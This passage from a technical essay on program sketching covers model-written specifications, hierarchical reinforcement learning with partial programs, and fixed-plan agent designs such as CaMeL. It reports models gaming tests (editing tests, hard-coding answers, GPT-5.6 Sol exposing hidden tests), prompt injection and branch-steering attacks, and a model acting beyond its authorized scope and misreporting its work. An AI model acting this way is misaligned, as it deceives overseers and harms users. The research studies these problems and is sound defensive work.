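Henniger and colleagues require a proof that each input has only one acceptable output. Every row of the sorting table except the last would fail this requirement. It also forces the programmer to make choices that may not matter. For example, a Sudoku puzzle can have several solutions, so their specification has to require the first in numerical order. A specification that requires the smallest number in a list when the programmer wanted the largest would still pass.

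To catch such mistakes, they recommend stating the same thing in several ways. Their specification for printing a number defines how to calculate each digit and also requires every character to lie between "0" and "9". The second condition is redundant if the calculation is right. If the programmer types 100 instead of 10 in the calculation, the two conditions conflict and the verifier reports the problem. The programmer has more to write, but the extra lines take no special skill.

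### Asking a model for the specification

People rarely have a formal specification ready, so researchers increasingly have models write one from a request in ordinary language. Lahiri calls this *intent formalization*. In his example, the instruction to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model usually writes code for the first reading without requesting clarification. A formal condition makes the choice visible, so the person can correct it before the code is in use.

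Some of these specifications are useful in practice. Lahiri reports that conditions written by models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from Java projects. But models make mistakes in specifications as they do in code, and showing them the code can make their specifications worse. In the experiments of *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote a well-formed specification that matched the original requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs they were given.

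Some of the other specifications accepted the faulty program. The researchers sorted these into "weak" ones, which were too loose to exclude the bug, and "misled" ones, which described the bug as if it were the requirement. More than half were misled, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 82%. It is therefore safer to write the specification before the program, or at least to hide the program from the model that writes the specification. Classic sketching puts the specification first by design, because the programmer supplies the reference program before the solver fills any holes.

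Vempaty and colleagues measured how often the request, specification, program and proof all agree. In their system, Claude Opus 4.7 writes both the specification and the program, and the system rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. On 687 programming problems with ten attempts each, 1,545 attempts produced a fully verified program, but 229 of these (14.8%) failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one likely cause, though the researchers note that errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures.

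Only 535 of the 1,316 programs that had passed both the proof and the hidden tests also passed an examination of their specifications. This examination included running the specification on correct and incorrect outputs, much as Lahiri proposes. The other 781 programs appeared correct and had valid proofs, but their specifications did not match the task closely enough.

The success rate over all 6,870 attempts was 7.8%. The best published result for the same problems was 5.5%, by GPT-5.5. Vempaty and colleagues warn that the two systems had different budgets and chances to repair mistakes, so the gap may mean little. Both rates are far below those for tasks where the model receives a finished specification.

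### Fillers that exploit the checker

A loose check is more dangerous if the filler looks for ways to pass it without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often language models do this. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, with a test that requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions.

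GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks taken from real software projects with many files, and 2.9% of the short, self-contained ones. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that checked for the test input and returned the expected answer. More elaborate methods included returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and counting the test's calls to the function so that the same input could give different outputs.

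The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models passed. On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told the model to stop and explain any flawed test. Under the same strict instructions, o3, another OpenAI model, passed 33% of the time. On the larger projects, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could end the task by flagging it for a human, but this option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

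The usual loop of proposing and repairing depends on giving models feedback and more attempts. Averaged over all models, this raised the success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the pass rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

All of these models date from 2025, but more recent ones have the same tendency. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better score. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

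METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
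| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but even that estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks and widens the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours.

A sketch with narrow holes prevents some of these tricks. If a filler could write any code for the bit-isolation task, it could store the correct answers for 0, 1 and 3 and return 0000 for everything else. That program would pass all three tests but be wrong on 12 of the 16 inputs. The sketch `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)` rules this out because its holes take only constants, which stay the same for every input. The sketch's two wrong completions that pass the same tests are right on 14 and 8 of the 16 inputs.

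A larger hole leaves more for the checker to do. Bursuc and colleagues withheld unit tests from the models because a model that can read the tests can easily write code that passes them. They also searched every answer for known ways of bypassing a proof, including some they had discovered in their own experiments, but such a search can miss new ones.

Restricting access to the tests is more dependable, but it can also make it harder for models to solve tasks legitimately. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. This blocked the main method Claude Opus 4.1 had used, which was editing the tests, but a model could still write code that recognised the test inputs.

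## Leaving choices to a reinforcement learner inside a written program

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. An *agent* observes the *state* of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called a *reward*, and repeats this in the next state. As it learns which actions lead to more total reward, it improves its *policy*, the rule that gives its action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* slightly below 1 once for every step the agent waits for it. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process*.

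An agent that starts with no knowledge wastes most of its early attempts. A person can prevent many of these wasted attempts by writing the agent's program and leaving choice points for training to fill. The written code is the fixed part of the sketch, the learning algorithm is the filler, and the trained choices, which can vary with the situation, are the completion. The reward replaces the specification, but it only ranks completions, so training never ends with a check that the program is correct.

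### Abstract machines

*Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997) introduced *hierarchical abstract machines*. Each machine is a small flow chart with four types of step. An action step does something in the environment, a call step runs another machine as a subroutine, and a stop step returns control to the caller. A choice step lists possible next steps and lets the learner choose one. A machine that repeatedly offers only "right" or "down" rules out every policy that chooses up or left.

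The test environment was a maze of corridors with obstacles, with about 3,600 states. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, but one move in five goes at a right angle to the intended direction. The program has three levels. At the top level, the agent chooses a direction at each intersection. At the middle level, it follows the corridor until it meets an obstacle, then chooses among four strategies, two that back away and two that follow the wall. The lowest level turns each strategy into single moves. Backing away gets past every obstacle in this maze but can waste time, while wall-following fails at obstacles that curve inwards. The programmers knew this but left the learner to find out which strategy suited each place.

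Parr and Russell compared this with *Q-learning*, a standard method that learns a value for every action in every state. Without the program, Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to perform as well as the learner with the program did after 270,000. After 20,000,000 iterations, it still had not matched that learner's final result. Parr and Russell point out that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put into the program. It is therefore weak evidence of how much a less suitable program would help.

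In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell added features that programmers expect, such as parameters, memory and interrupts, to an earlier language. With a parameter, one routine for crossing a room can serve every direction. With an interrupt, a robot can clean its camera lens whenever it gets dirty, without a check after every step. Their program for a robot that delivers mail and patrols a building needed 9 machines, compared with 63 in the earlier language.

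They then built these ideas into Lisp, an established programming language, to create ALisp, which Andre and Russell (2002) use in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Later versions control several things at once. *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Marthi, 2005) presents a version of ALisp whose programs run as parallel threads. In *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Keepaway*, Bai, Russell and Chen (2017) wrote an abstract machine for one player in a simulated football exercise and ran several copies of it.

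### The decision problem at the choice points

Parr and Russell's central result is that an environment and a partial program together form a new decision problem whose policies are the completions of the program.

The construction starts with *joint states*, each of which combines a state of the environment with the program's current position and memory. In most joint states the program determines the next step, so the construction can drop them and keep only those at choice points, where the learner has something to decide. The agent may take any number of steps between choice points, so the new problem is a *semi-Markov* decision process, in which actions can last for different lengths of time.

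Parr and Russell prove that the best policy for this smaller problem is also the best policy the program allows in the original environment. Later authors call this *hierarchical optimality*. If someone knows the environment's probabilities, they can solve the smaller problem directly. For the maze, constructing the smaller problem took 866 seconds and solving it took 185, compared with 4,544 seconds for the original. For the mail robot, Andre and Russell's program reduced 38,400 states to 7,816 choice points and cut the number of values to learn from 307,200 to 15,800.

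A learner can also work on the smaller problem without ever constructing it. It keeps a table of estimates Q(ω, a), where ω (omega) is a joint state at a choice point and a is one of the choices there. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward from making that choice and choosing well afterwards. After every choice, the learner sets a running reward R to 0 and a running discount B to 1. Each step in the environment, with reward r and discount factor β (beta), then updates both, R first:

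R ← R + B × r

B ← B × β

When the program reaches the next choice point, ω′, the learner corrects its estimate for the previous choice:

Q(ω, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(ω, a) + α × [R + B × max Q(ω′, u)]

The maximum is over the choices u available at ω′, and α (alpha) is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a choice leads to two steps, each with a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Then R is −1.9 and B is 0.81. If the best value at the next choice point is 10, the expression in brackets is −1.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. With an old estimate of 4 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is 5.1.

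In an environment with finitely many states, these estimates lead to the best choice at every choice point with probability 1. The proof requires the agent to keep exploring and the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace.

### The taxi task

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* uses a task small enough to count every policy. A taxi drives on a grid of 25 cells, four of which are marked. A passenger waits at one marked cell and wants to go to a marked cell, possibly the same one. Every action subtracts one point, a delivery adds 20, and trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place subtracts 10. The taxi can be in any of 25 cells, the passenger can be at any of the four marked cells or in the taxi, and there are four possible destinations, so the task has 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The taxi has six actions: four moves,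 picking up and dropping off.

Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, give an ALisp program for a similar task. A version for a single passenger, in simplified notation, reads:

```
def serve():
    navigate(passenger.location)
    pick_up()
    navigate(passenger.destination)
    drop_off()

def navigate(target):
    while taxi.position != target:
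        move(choose(north, south, east, west))
```

The programmer has fixed the order of the trip, the target of each leg, and when to pick up and drop off. The only choice point is the direction of each move. The table shows how many policies this leaves. The last column gives the base-2 logarithm of that count, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one policy.

| What the learner decides | Possible policies | Bits |
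|---|---|---|
| Any action in any state | 6⁵⁰⁰ | about 1,292 |
| The direction, based on the full state | 4⁴⁸⁰ | 960 |
| The direction, based only on cell and target | 4¹⁰⁰ | 200 |

The program sets the action in 20 states, the 16 in which the taxi has reached the waiting passenger and the 4 in which it has brought the passenger to the destination. The learner picks a direction in the other 480. If its choice may depend only on the taxi's cell and target, the learner needs 25 × 4 = 100 table entries, and it never uses the four for which the taxi is already at the target.

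Most of the reduction therefore comes from ignoring whether the passenger is on board and where they want to go next, neither of which matters while the taxi is heading for a cell. The restriction still allows the best policy in this task, which is always to fetch the passenger by a shortest route and deliver them by another.

Dietterich's learning curves show how much it helps to ignore irrelevant information. He tested a harder version of the taxi task, in which the taxi sometimes slips sideways and the passenger may change destination during the trip. His program, looser than the one above, divided the job into fetching, delivering and navigating but let the learner choose among the steps of each. With irrelevant information removed, the learner reached the best policy its program allowed after about 40,000 steps, while ordinary Q-learning needed roughly twice as many to reach the same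 level. With the same program but the full state to consider, the learner converged more slowly than ordinary Q-learning.

### Splitting the value of a choice

To ignore information safely, a learner has to know which rewards a choice can affect. ALisp divides the value of a choice into three parts:

Q(ω, u) = Qr(ω, u) + Qc(ω, u) + Qe(ω, u)

Qr is the expected reward while the agent carries out the chosen action or subroutine. Qc is the expected reward from then until the enclosing subroutine finishes, and Qe is the expected reward after that.

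Suppose the taxi is three moves from the passenger, the trip to the destination takes another five, and the moves are reliable. The table compares two first moves inside `navigate`, assuming the taxi drives well afterwards and future rewards are not discounted.

| First move | Qr | Qc | Qe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the passenger | −1 | −2 | 13 | 10 |
| Away from the passenger | −1 | −4 | 13 | 8 |

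Qe is the 20 points for the delivery minus one for picking up the passenger, five for the trip and one for dropping off. It is the same in both rows because `navigate` can end only at the passenger's cell, whatever route the taxi takes. The learner can therefore ignore Qe when choosing a direction. It can also ignore the passenger's destination, which affects only Qe. Qr is always −1, so the only part left to learn is Qc, which depends on the cell and the target.

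Some choices require Qe. In the version by Marthi and colleagues, several passengers are waiting, some pay more than others, and the learner chooses whom to serve. Suppose serving one passenger earns 10 points by the end of the trip but leaves the taxi in a remote corner, where it can expect to earn 20 more. Serving another earns 8 points and leaves the taxi in the centre, where it can expect to earn 25 more. The second passenger is the better choice overall, 33 points to 30, but a learner that counts only Qr and Qc picks the first.

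Dietterich's method omits Qe unless the programmer supplies a substitute by hand. Marthi and colleagues tested a learner without Qe on a 6 × 6 grid with two passengers. Its final policy was slightly inferior because it too often served generous passengers going to distant places.

The difficulty with Qe is that it covers the whole future, so it can depend on almost every detail of the environment. Marthi and colleagues calculate it instead of learning it directly. The calling routine already has estimates of how good each possible situation is when the subroutine ends, so the learner only has to estimate which situation its choice will lead to:

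Qe(ω, u) = Σ P(ω′ | ω, u) × V(ω′)

The sum is over the joint states ω′ in which the subroutine might end. P is the probability of ending there, and V is the value of continuing from there. `navigate` can end in only one such state. Adding a fuel gauge would make more than one possible, because a taxi that took a detour would arrive with less fuel. In the experiment with two passengers, calculating Qe this way did slightly better than learning it directly.

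### What the written program guarantees

The learner can select only from the options at a choice point, whatever it has learned. With the program above, the taxi can't try to pick up a passenger at the wrong cell, even at the start of training or in a position it has never visited. That would still be true if a neural network replaced the table. But the program restricts only what the agent tries to do, not what happens as a result. In Parr and Russell's maze, an agent that may choose only right or down can still slip upwards when it tries to go right.

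The program also doesn't guarantee good choices in unfamiliar states. The proof of convergence assumes that the learner keeps trying every choice, and a learner that stops early may have poor estimates. If the table sends the taxi east from one cell and back west from the next, `navigate` never finishes. In a world this small, someone could test the trained table on all 96 combinations of cell and target that require a move. Larger environments and policies stored in neural networks need other verification methods.

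A subroutine's name doesn't guarantee its behavior either. Andre and Russell wrote their mail robot's program assuming the robot would patrol four locations until mail arrived. Under the rewards they had set, however, it was better to wait in the mail room, because the penalty for late deliveries was high. The program called a routine named `Nav` to travel to each location but left the route to the learner. The robot learned to use `Nav` to stay in the mail room. The code allowed this because it didn't force the robot to arrive anywhere.

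When Andre and Russell tightened the program to prevent loitering, `Nav` took the robot to its destinations as intended, but the robot earned less reward. Which version is better depends on why they wanted a patrol. If it was only a means of earning rewards, the first robot had found a better plan, but if patrolling mattered for a reason not included in the rewards, they were right to require it. Andre and Russell suggest that designers inspect what an agent has learned and revise the program accordingly, much as they would debug ordinary code.

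The main drawback of a written program is that it may rule out the best policy. In Dietterich's harder taxi task, the passenger has a 30% chance of changing destination once the taxi has driven one cell from the pick-up point. The short program above looks up the destination only once, so the taxi would drive to the old one, try to drop the passenger off there, and incur the penalty. The programmer could fix this by making the loop look up the destination before every move. Dietterich's own program could recover from the change, but it responded slowly because it finished each subroutine before choosing again. Ordinary Q-learning took longer to become competent but eventually did better.

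Dietterich also found a way to recover the lost performance. As training went on, he let the agent run for fewer and fewer steps before returning to the top of the program to choose again, until it did so after every step. Performance dropped for a while and then rose to the optimum. But the agent no longer has to finish a subroutine it has started, so a programmer can't rely on it to do so.

The same limit would apply if a language model wrote the partial program. The learner would search for the best completion of that program, so it could not find a strategy that the program ruled out.

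### Who supplies the rest of the problem

Someone also has to define the states and the rewards. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *A Programming Language With a POMDP Inside*, asked scientists unfamiliar with artificial intelligence to define states for some simple crowdsourcing problems. None managed it satisfactorily, even after an introduction to the theory. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that writing the program may not be the hardest part for a newcomer.

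Lin and colleagues therefore divide the work. Experts write basic operations, each with a mathematical model of what it does, and other people combine these into programs with choice points. One program for improving a piece of text reads:

```
(define (improve text)
  (choose
    (improve (c-imp text))
    text))
```

At each choice, the program either pays a crowd worker to improve the text and starts again, or returns the text as it is. The expert's model of `c-imp` gives the cost of a worker and the probable quality of the new text. A planner uses the model to decide when to stop paying for improvements. Someone still has to specify how good the text needs to be, or how much an improvement is worth.

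*Adaptation-Based Programming in Haskell* (Bauer, Erwig and colleagues, 2011) applies the idea to ordinary software. A programmer who doesn't know which data structure will run fastest can mark the choice as adaptive and supply the running time as feedback. Like a hole in SKETCH, an adaptive value has a single setting by default, but that setting can change between runs. The programmer can also make the setting depend on context. In the paper's example, a rock-paper-scissors program learns a separate strategy for each opponent when given the opponent's name.

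### Looser ways to guide a learner

A *policy sketch* is a list of subtask names, such as "get wood, use workbench", with no definitions. The learner trains a small policy for each name and uses it in every task whose list includes that name, so it gradually learns what the name means from the rewards in many tasks. Yang, Inala and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments*, credit Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) with showing that these lists can help an agent learn. The list fixes the order of the subtasks but doesn't forbid any action within them.

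Yang and colleagues, including Solar-Lezama, attach an exact condition to each subtask's name. "Get wood", for example, means that the agent has one more piece of wood and the area where it got the wood has one fewer. They train a policy for each subtask in advance. In earlier systems of this kind, the user had to list the subtasks for every new task. This is particularly hard when the agent can see only part of the map, because the right list may depend on what is hidden.

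In their system, a solver writes the list of subtasks. A trained model first predicts several possible versions of the hidden map, and the solver finds a list that reaches the goal in as many of them as possible. The agent follows this list for a set number of steps, and then the system predicts again using what the agent has seen. In one example, the agent has to find a gem, and the first list is "get gem". After 20 steps without finding one, the system predicts that the gem is behind a stone barrier. The new list is to collect wood and iron, make an axe, break through the stone and get the gem.

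Yang and colleagues compared this with a learner that had no program and one that received a correct program for each task. The table gives the percentage of new tasks each completed in time.

| Environment | No program | Synthesized program | Correct program supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game | 22 | 70 | 76 |
| Boxes and keys | 85 | 90 | 97 |
| Crafting game with a simulated ant | 12 | 40 | 43 |

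The programs helped much more in the crafting games, where the agent has to gather materials and make tools in the right order. In the first game, the success rate fell from 70% to 48% when the system made random guesses about the map, and to 42% when the solver assumed the best about everything hidden. This method reverses the usual roles, since a solver writes the plan and trained policies carry out its steps. A person still has to define the subtasks, but only once for each type of environment.

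A *reward machine* structures the agent's rewards without restricting its actions. The person writes a small flow chart that tracks progress through a task and determines the rewards at each stage. For the taxi, it could have a "waiting" stage and an "aboard" stage. Picking up the passenger would move the machine to the second stage and give the agent a small bonus, and delivering them would give it the full 20 points. Because the machine records that the passenger is already aboard, it gives the bonus only once per trip. The agent can also learn more from each move, since it can calculate what the same move would have earned at either stage and update its estimates for both.

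All six actions remain available in all 500 states, so there are still 6⁵⁰⁰ possible policies. The taxi can still try to pick up a passenger in an empty cell, and must learn from the penalty not to do so. But the programmer can't accidentally exclude the best policy, though a badly chosen bonus could give a worse one a higher total reward.

A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that would break a rule. Suppose the rule is that the taxi may not pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place. The taxi then has only its four moves in 480 states, plus one legal pick-up or drop-off in the other 20. This leaves 4⁴⁸⁰ × 5²⁰ policies, or about 1,006 bits, close to the 960 bits of the written program when the learner uses the full state. The shield and the program differ only in those 20 states, where the program makes the taxi pick up or drop off the passenger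 but the shield only allows it, so a shielded taxi could reach the passenger's cell and drive on.

The pick-up rule depends only on the current state, but many useful rules concern what might happen later. Dietterich describes a taxi that uses one unit of fuel per cell and is penalised if it runs out before delivering the passenger. To keep it from running out, a shield would have to block any move that left too little fuel to reach the filling station. This works if the shield has an accurate map and the taxi always moves in the chosen direction. If the taxi sometimes slips sideways, the shield can hold some fuel in reserve, but a long enough series of slips could still use it up.

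## Giving language-model agents a fixed plan with open steps

A language model can take the learner's place in a written program. The program calls the model at each open step, checks its answer and carries on. Ordinary code fixes the order of the steps, the tools available at each one and how data moves between them, and the model can't edit any of this. SKETCH fills a hole once, before anyone uses the program, whereas here the model fills it again on every run.

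Unlike a constant, which CEGIS can test in advance against all 16 four-bit words, a model's reading of an invoice can't be tested before the invoice arrives. The program therefore has to check each answer as it comes in, and it can check only what code can compute.

### One open step

For each open step, the programmer decides five things:

1. Which inputs the model sees.
2. What type of value it must return.
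3. Which tools it may use while working on the answer, if any.
4. What condition the answer must meet before the program uses it.
5. What happens if the answer fails: the program stops, tries again or asks a person.

Suppose a small firm wants to pay its suppliers' invoices automatically, but only suppliers on its list and never more than 500 at a time. In simplified notation, the program could read:

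```
def pay_invoice(document):
    payee, amount = fill("Find the payee and the total due.",
                         inputs  = document,
                         returns = (Name, PositiveNumber),
                         tools   = none,
                         retries = 2)
    if payee not in approved or amount > 500:
        return ask_owner(document, payee, amount)
    pay(approved[payee].account, amount)
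```

If the model's answer isn't a name and a positive number, `fill` tries twice more and then stops the program. The return type works as it does in a typed hole, and here it rejects negative amounts such as −200, which the cap of 500 would allow. The function `ask_owner` passes the invoice to a person without paying it.

| Possible outcome | Can the program cause it? |
|---|---|
| A company that isn't on the list gets paid | No |
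| Money goes to a bank account printed on a forged invoice | No, the account number comes from the firm's records |
| A single run pays more than 500 | No |
| The model emails the invoice to a stranger | No, the step has no tools |
| The firm pays 480 on an invoice for 48 | Yes |
| The wrong supplier on the list gets paid | Yes |
| The firm pays the same invoice twice | Yes, if the program runs on it twice |

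The first four rows remain true no matter what the model returns, even if the invoice contains text written to mislead it. The others depend on the model or on how people use the program, though more code can reduce that dependence. A monthly cap would limit total payments, since 100 runs can pay out as much as 50,000. The program could also require the amount to appear somewhere in the document, which would catch an invented figure but not a subtotal mistaken for the total.

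All of this assumes that the model can reach the bank only through `pay`. If it runs on a computer where it can find the firm's banking password, it could make other payments that the cap doesn't limit.

### How errors add up

A longer program gives the model more chances to go wrong. If five steps each independently succeed 98% of the time, the whole run succeeds 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of the time. If the checks catch and correct four in five errors, the error rate of each step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the whole run succeeds 0.996⁵ = 98.0% of the time.

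Catching an error is usually easier than correcting it. If the same checks only stop the program, 90.4% of runs still finish correctly, 7.7% stop and 1.9% finish with an undetected error. For payments, stopping may be nearly as good as correcting the error, because a stopped run takes up a few minutes of someone's time and a wrong payment can do much more harm.

Real errors are seldom independent. A badly scanned invoice may cause errors in several steps of one run but none in other runs, which makes the 90.4% too low. If all the errors fell in the same runs, 98% of runs would succeed without any checks. The figure for the checks is more likely to be too high. A model that misreads a total may misread it again when checking it, and then the checks will catch far fewer than four errors in five.

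### Plans that a document can't change

An ordinary agent reads everything it has collected so far and then decides what to do next. This exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a line on an invoice telling it to email out the customer list.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks this by dividing the work between two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a Python program. A second, quarantined model reads documents and web pages when that program calls it, but has no tools of its own. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can enforce rules such as "never email private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it".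 The contents of a document can affect which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new one.

The planning model in effect writes the fixed part of a sketch, and the quarantined model fills the holes. Nothing the agent reads later can change the plan, but unless someone reads the plan first, that is the only sense in which it is fixed.

Wrong values remain a problem, as in the invoice example. *SPA* (2026) points out that a fixed plan can still pass an attacker's values to a sensitive tool. Its planner writes in a limited language that makes every dependency between steps visible, so that a checker can examine the whole plan before it has any outside effect. This is hard to do in Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python keeps features that prevent strong guarantees about where data can flow, such as errors that change which code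 runs next.

Another approach is to restrict which source may fill each part of an action. In an example from *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs have to influence the spreadsheets, but they should not influence the choice of repository, which the user has already made. The same division is written by hand into the invoice program, which takes the amount from the supplier's document and the account number from the firm's records.

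Such rules need tools whose arguments indicate what a call will do. Code can compare an amount with 500, but some agents operate a computer through its screen, and their main tool is `click(x, y)`, which might close a window or delete a file depending on what is at that position. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to these agents and then attacked the result. The agents' plans routinely included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed its plan exactly, clicked on the fake notice and landed on a site the attacker had chosen. The researchers call this *branch steering*, and neither of the two defences they tried stopped it reliably.

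### What the restriction costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task completion on 97 office tasks, such as sending messages and booking hotels, with each task divided among several agents. They also tested Multi-CaMeL, their stricter version, which also controls what information one agent may send another, because individually safe agents can be unsafe together. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and its last column gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without CaMeL.

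| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

The task figures for Fable 5 cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse. With CaMeL, at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded against any model, and with multi-CaMeL none did.

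On this test, the protection lowered GPT-5.5's task success by 13 points, though none of the attacks had worked on the model without it. The protection may still be useful, because the test used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who could adapt their attacks broke every leading model they tried.

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that multi-CaMeL tends to reduce performance less as models improve, but the trend is uneven. In a second test, on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, ordinary CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's success rate from 87.5% to 82.1% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%, a larger drop than GPT-4.1's.

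Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before receiving any data. Sometimes a tool's result made an extra step necessary. An unrestricted agent could add the step, but a CaMeL agent could only follow the branches already in its plan. In other cases, an agent couldn't get data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without detecting the change. A condition comparing the two sets of dates would have caught this. The planner also needed the exact format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions.

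Screens are much harder to plan for. In the tests by Foerster and colleagues, the average plan for a screen task had 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for office tasks with well-defined tools. About half of each screen plan consisted of fallbacks that didn't run. For example, the planner would write a branch for the agent to close a cookie notice if one was visible and otherwise go on to the search box.

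Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a leading agent's performance. That is 62 successes on 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without restrictions. A task counted as solved if any of five separately written plans worked. With one plan per task, the design solved 31, or 28%. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, a modest increase. Success depended mainly on the planner, and the models in this study all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

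### Holes that nobody marked

Most people give agents instructions in ordinary language, such as "pay this month's invoices". That instruction has holes too, such as whether to pay an invoice dated last month that arrived today, or one the firm is disputing. Nothing in it marks these missing decisions the way `??` does in a sketch. The agent has to make them, and unless it asks or reports its choice, the user may never learn that there was one to make.

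Researchers create such holes on purpose to test agents. *ClarEval* (2026) takes a clear programming task and either removes a requirement, such as the sort order, or replaces a precise term with a vague one. It instructs the agent to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. Users rarely give this instruction, so an agent may ask less often in normal use.

*AM-Bench* (2026) counts an agent as asking only if it makes an explicit request to the user. An agent gets no credit for noting its uncertainty in its private reasoning or for stopping without producing anything. When an agent asks, the benchmark estimates how well the run would have turned out by using the average result of three runs with complete instructions. This estimate is generous, because a question about a trivial detail gets as much credit as one about the missing requirement.

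*CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to ask a question. The trained agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, more than any of the methods it was compared with. An agent that always asked would score 100% on this measure but annoy users whose instructions were complete, so the paper also measures how often the agent was right about whether to ask, across vague and complete instructions together. It was right 83.95% of the time. Some methods with similar scores on the first measure differed substantially on the second.

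*CONTRA* (2026) penalizes needless questions. It includes 80 complete programming tasks alongside 419 incomplete ones, and any question about a complete task lowers a method's precision. One of the methods it tests, ClarifyGPT, finds questions much as TiCoder does, by comparing the outputs of several candidate programs, and has the same limitation.

Coding agents face larger holes when a client describes a whole product. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and seven other models 100 such projects with incomplete requirements. It scores their understanding of the requirements separately from the software they build, since an agent can ask the right questions and still write a faulty program. Another model plays the client. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also uses a model to answer the agent's questions, and gives that model the complete task description. Real clients often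 haven't yet decided what they want, so these tests may overstate how much asking questions helps.

A written program doesn't depend on the agent's judgement about when to ask the owner. The invoice program asks whenever the model returns an amount over 500, but it has no rule for disputed invoices because its author didn't think of that case.

### Limits in words and limits in code

People also state limits in ordinary language, and an agent might not keep to them. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the company's tests, relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had trouble with "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could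 be unsafe. It also sometimes did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done.

It is unclear from the published accounts how often this happened, but they show that OpenAI, a leading developer, could not get a model to respect its authorized scope reliably enough to sell it. In an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has to balance "staying within scope" against "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into difficulties. Training a model to persist may also train it to get around a refusal.

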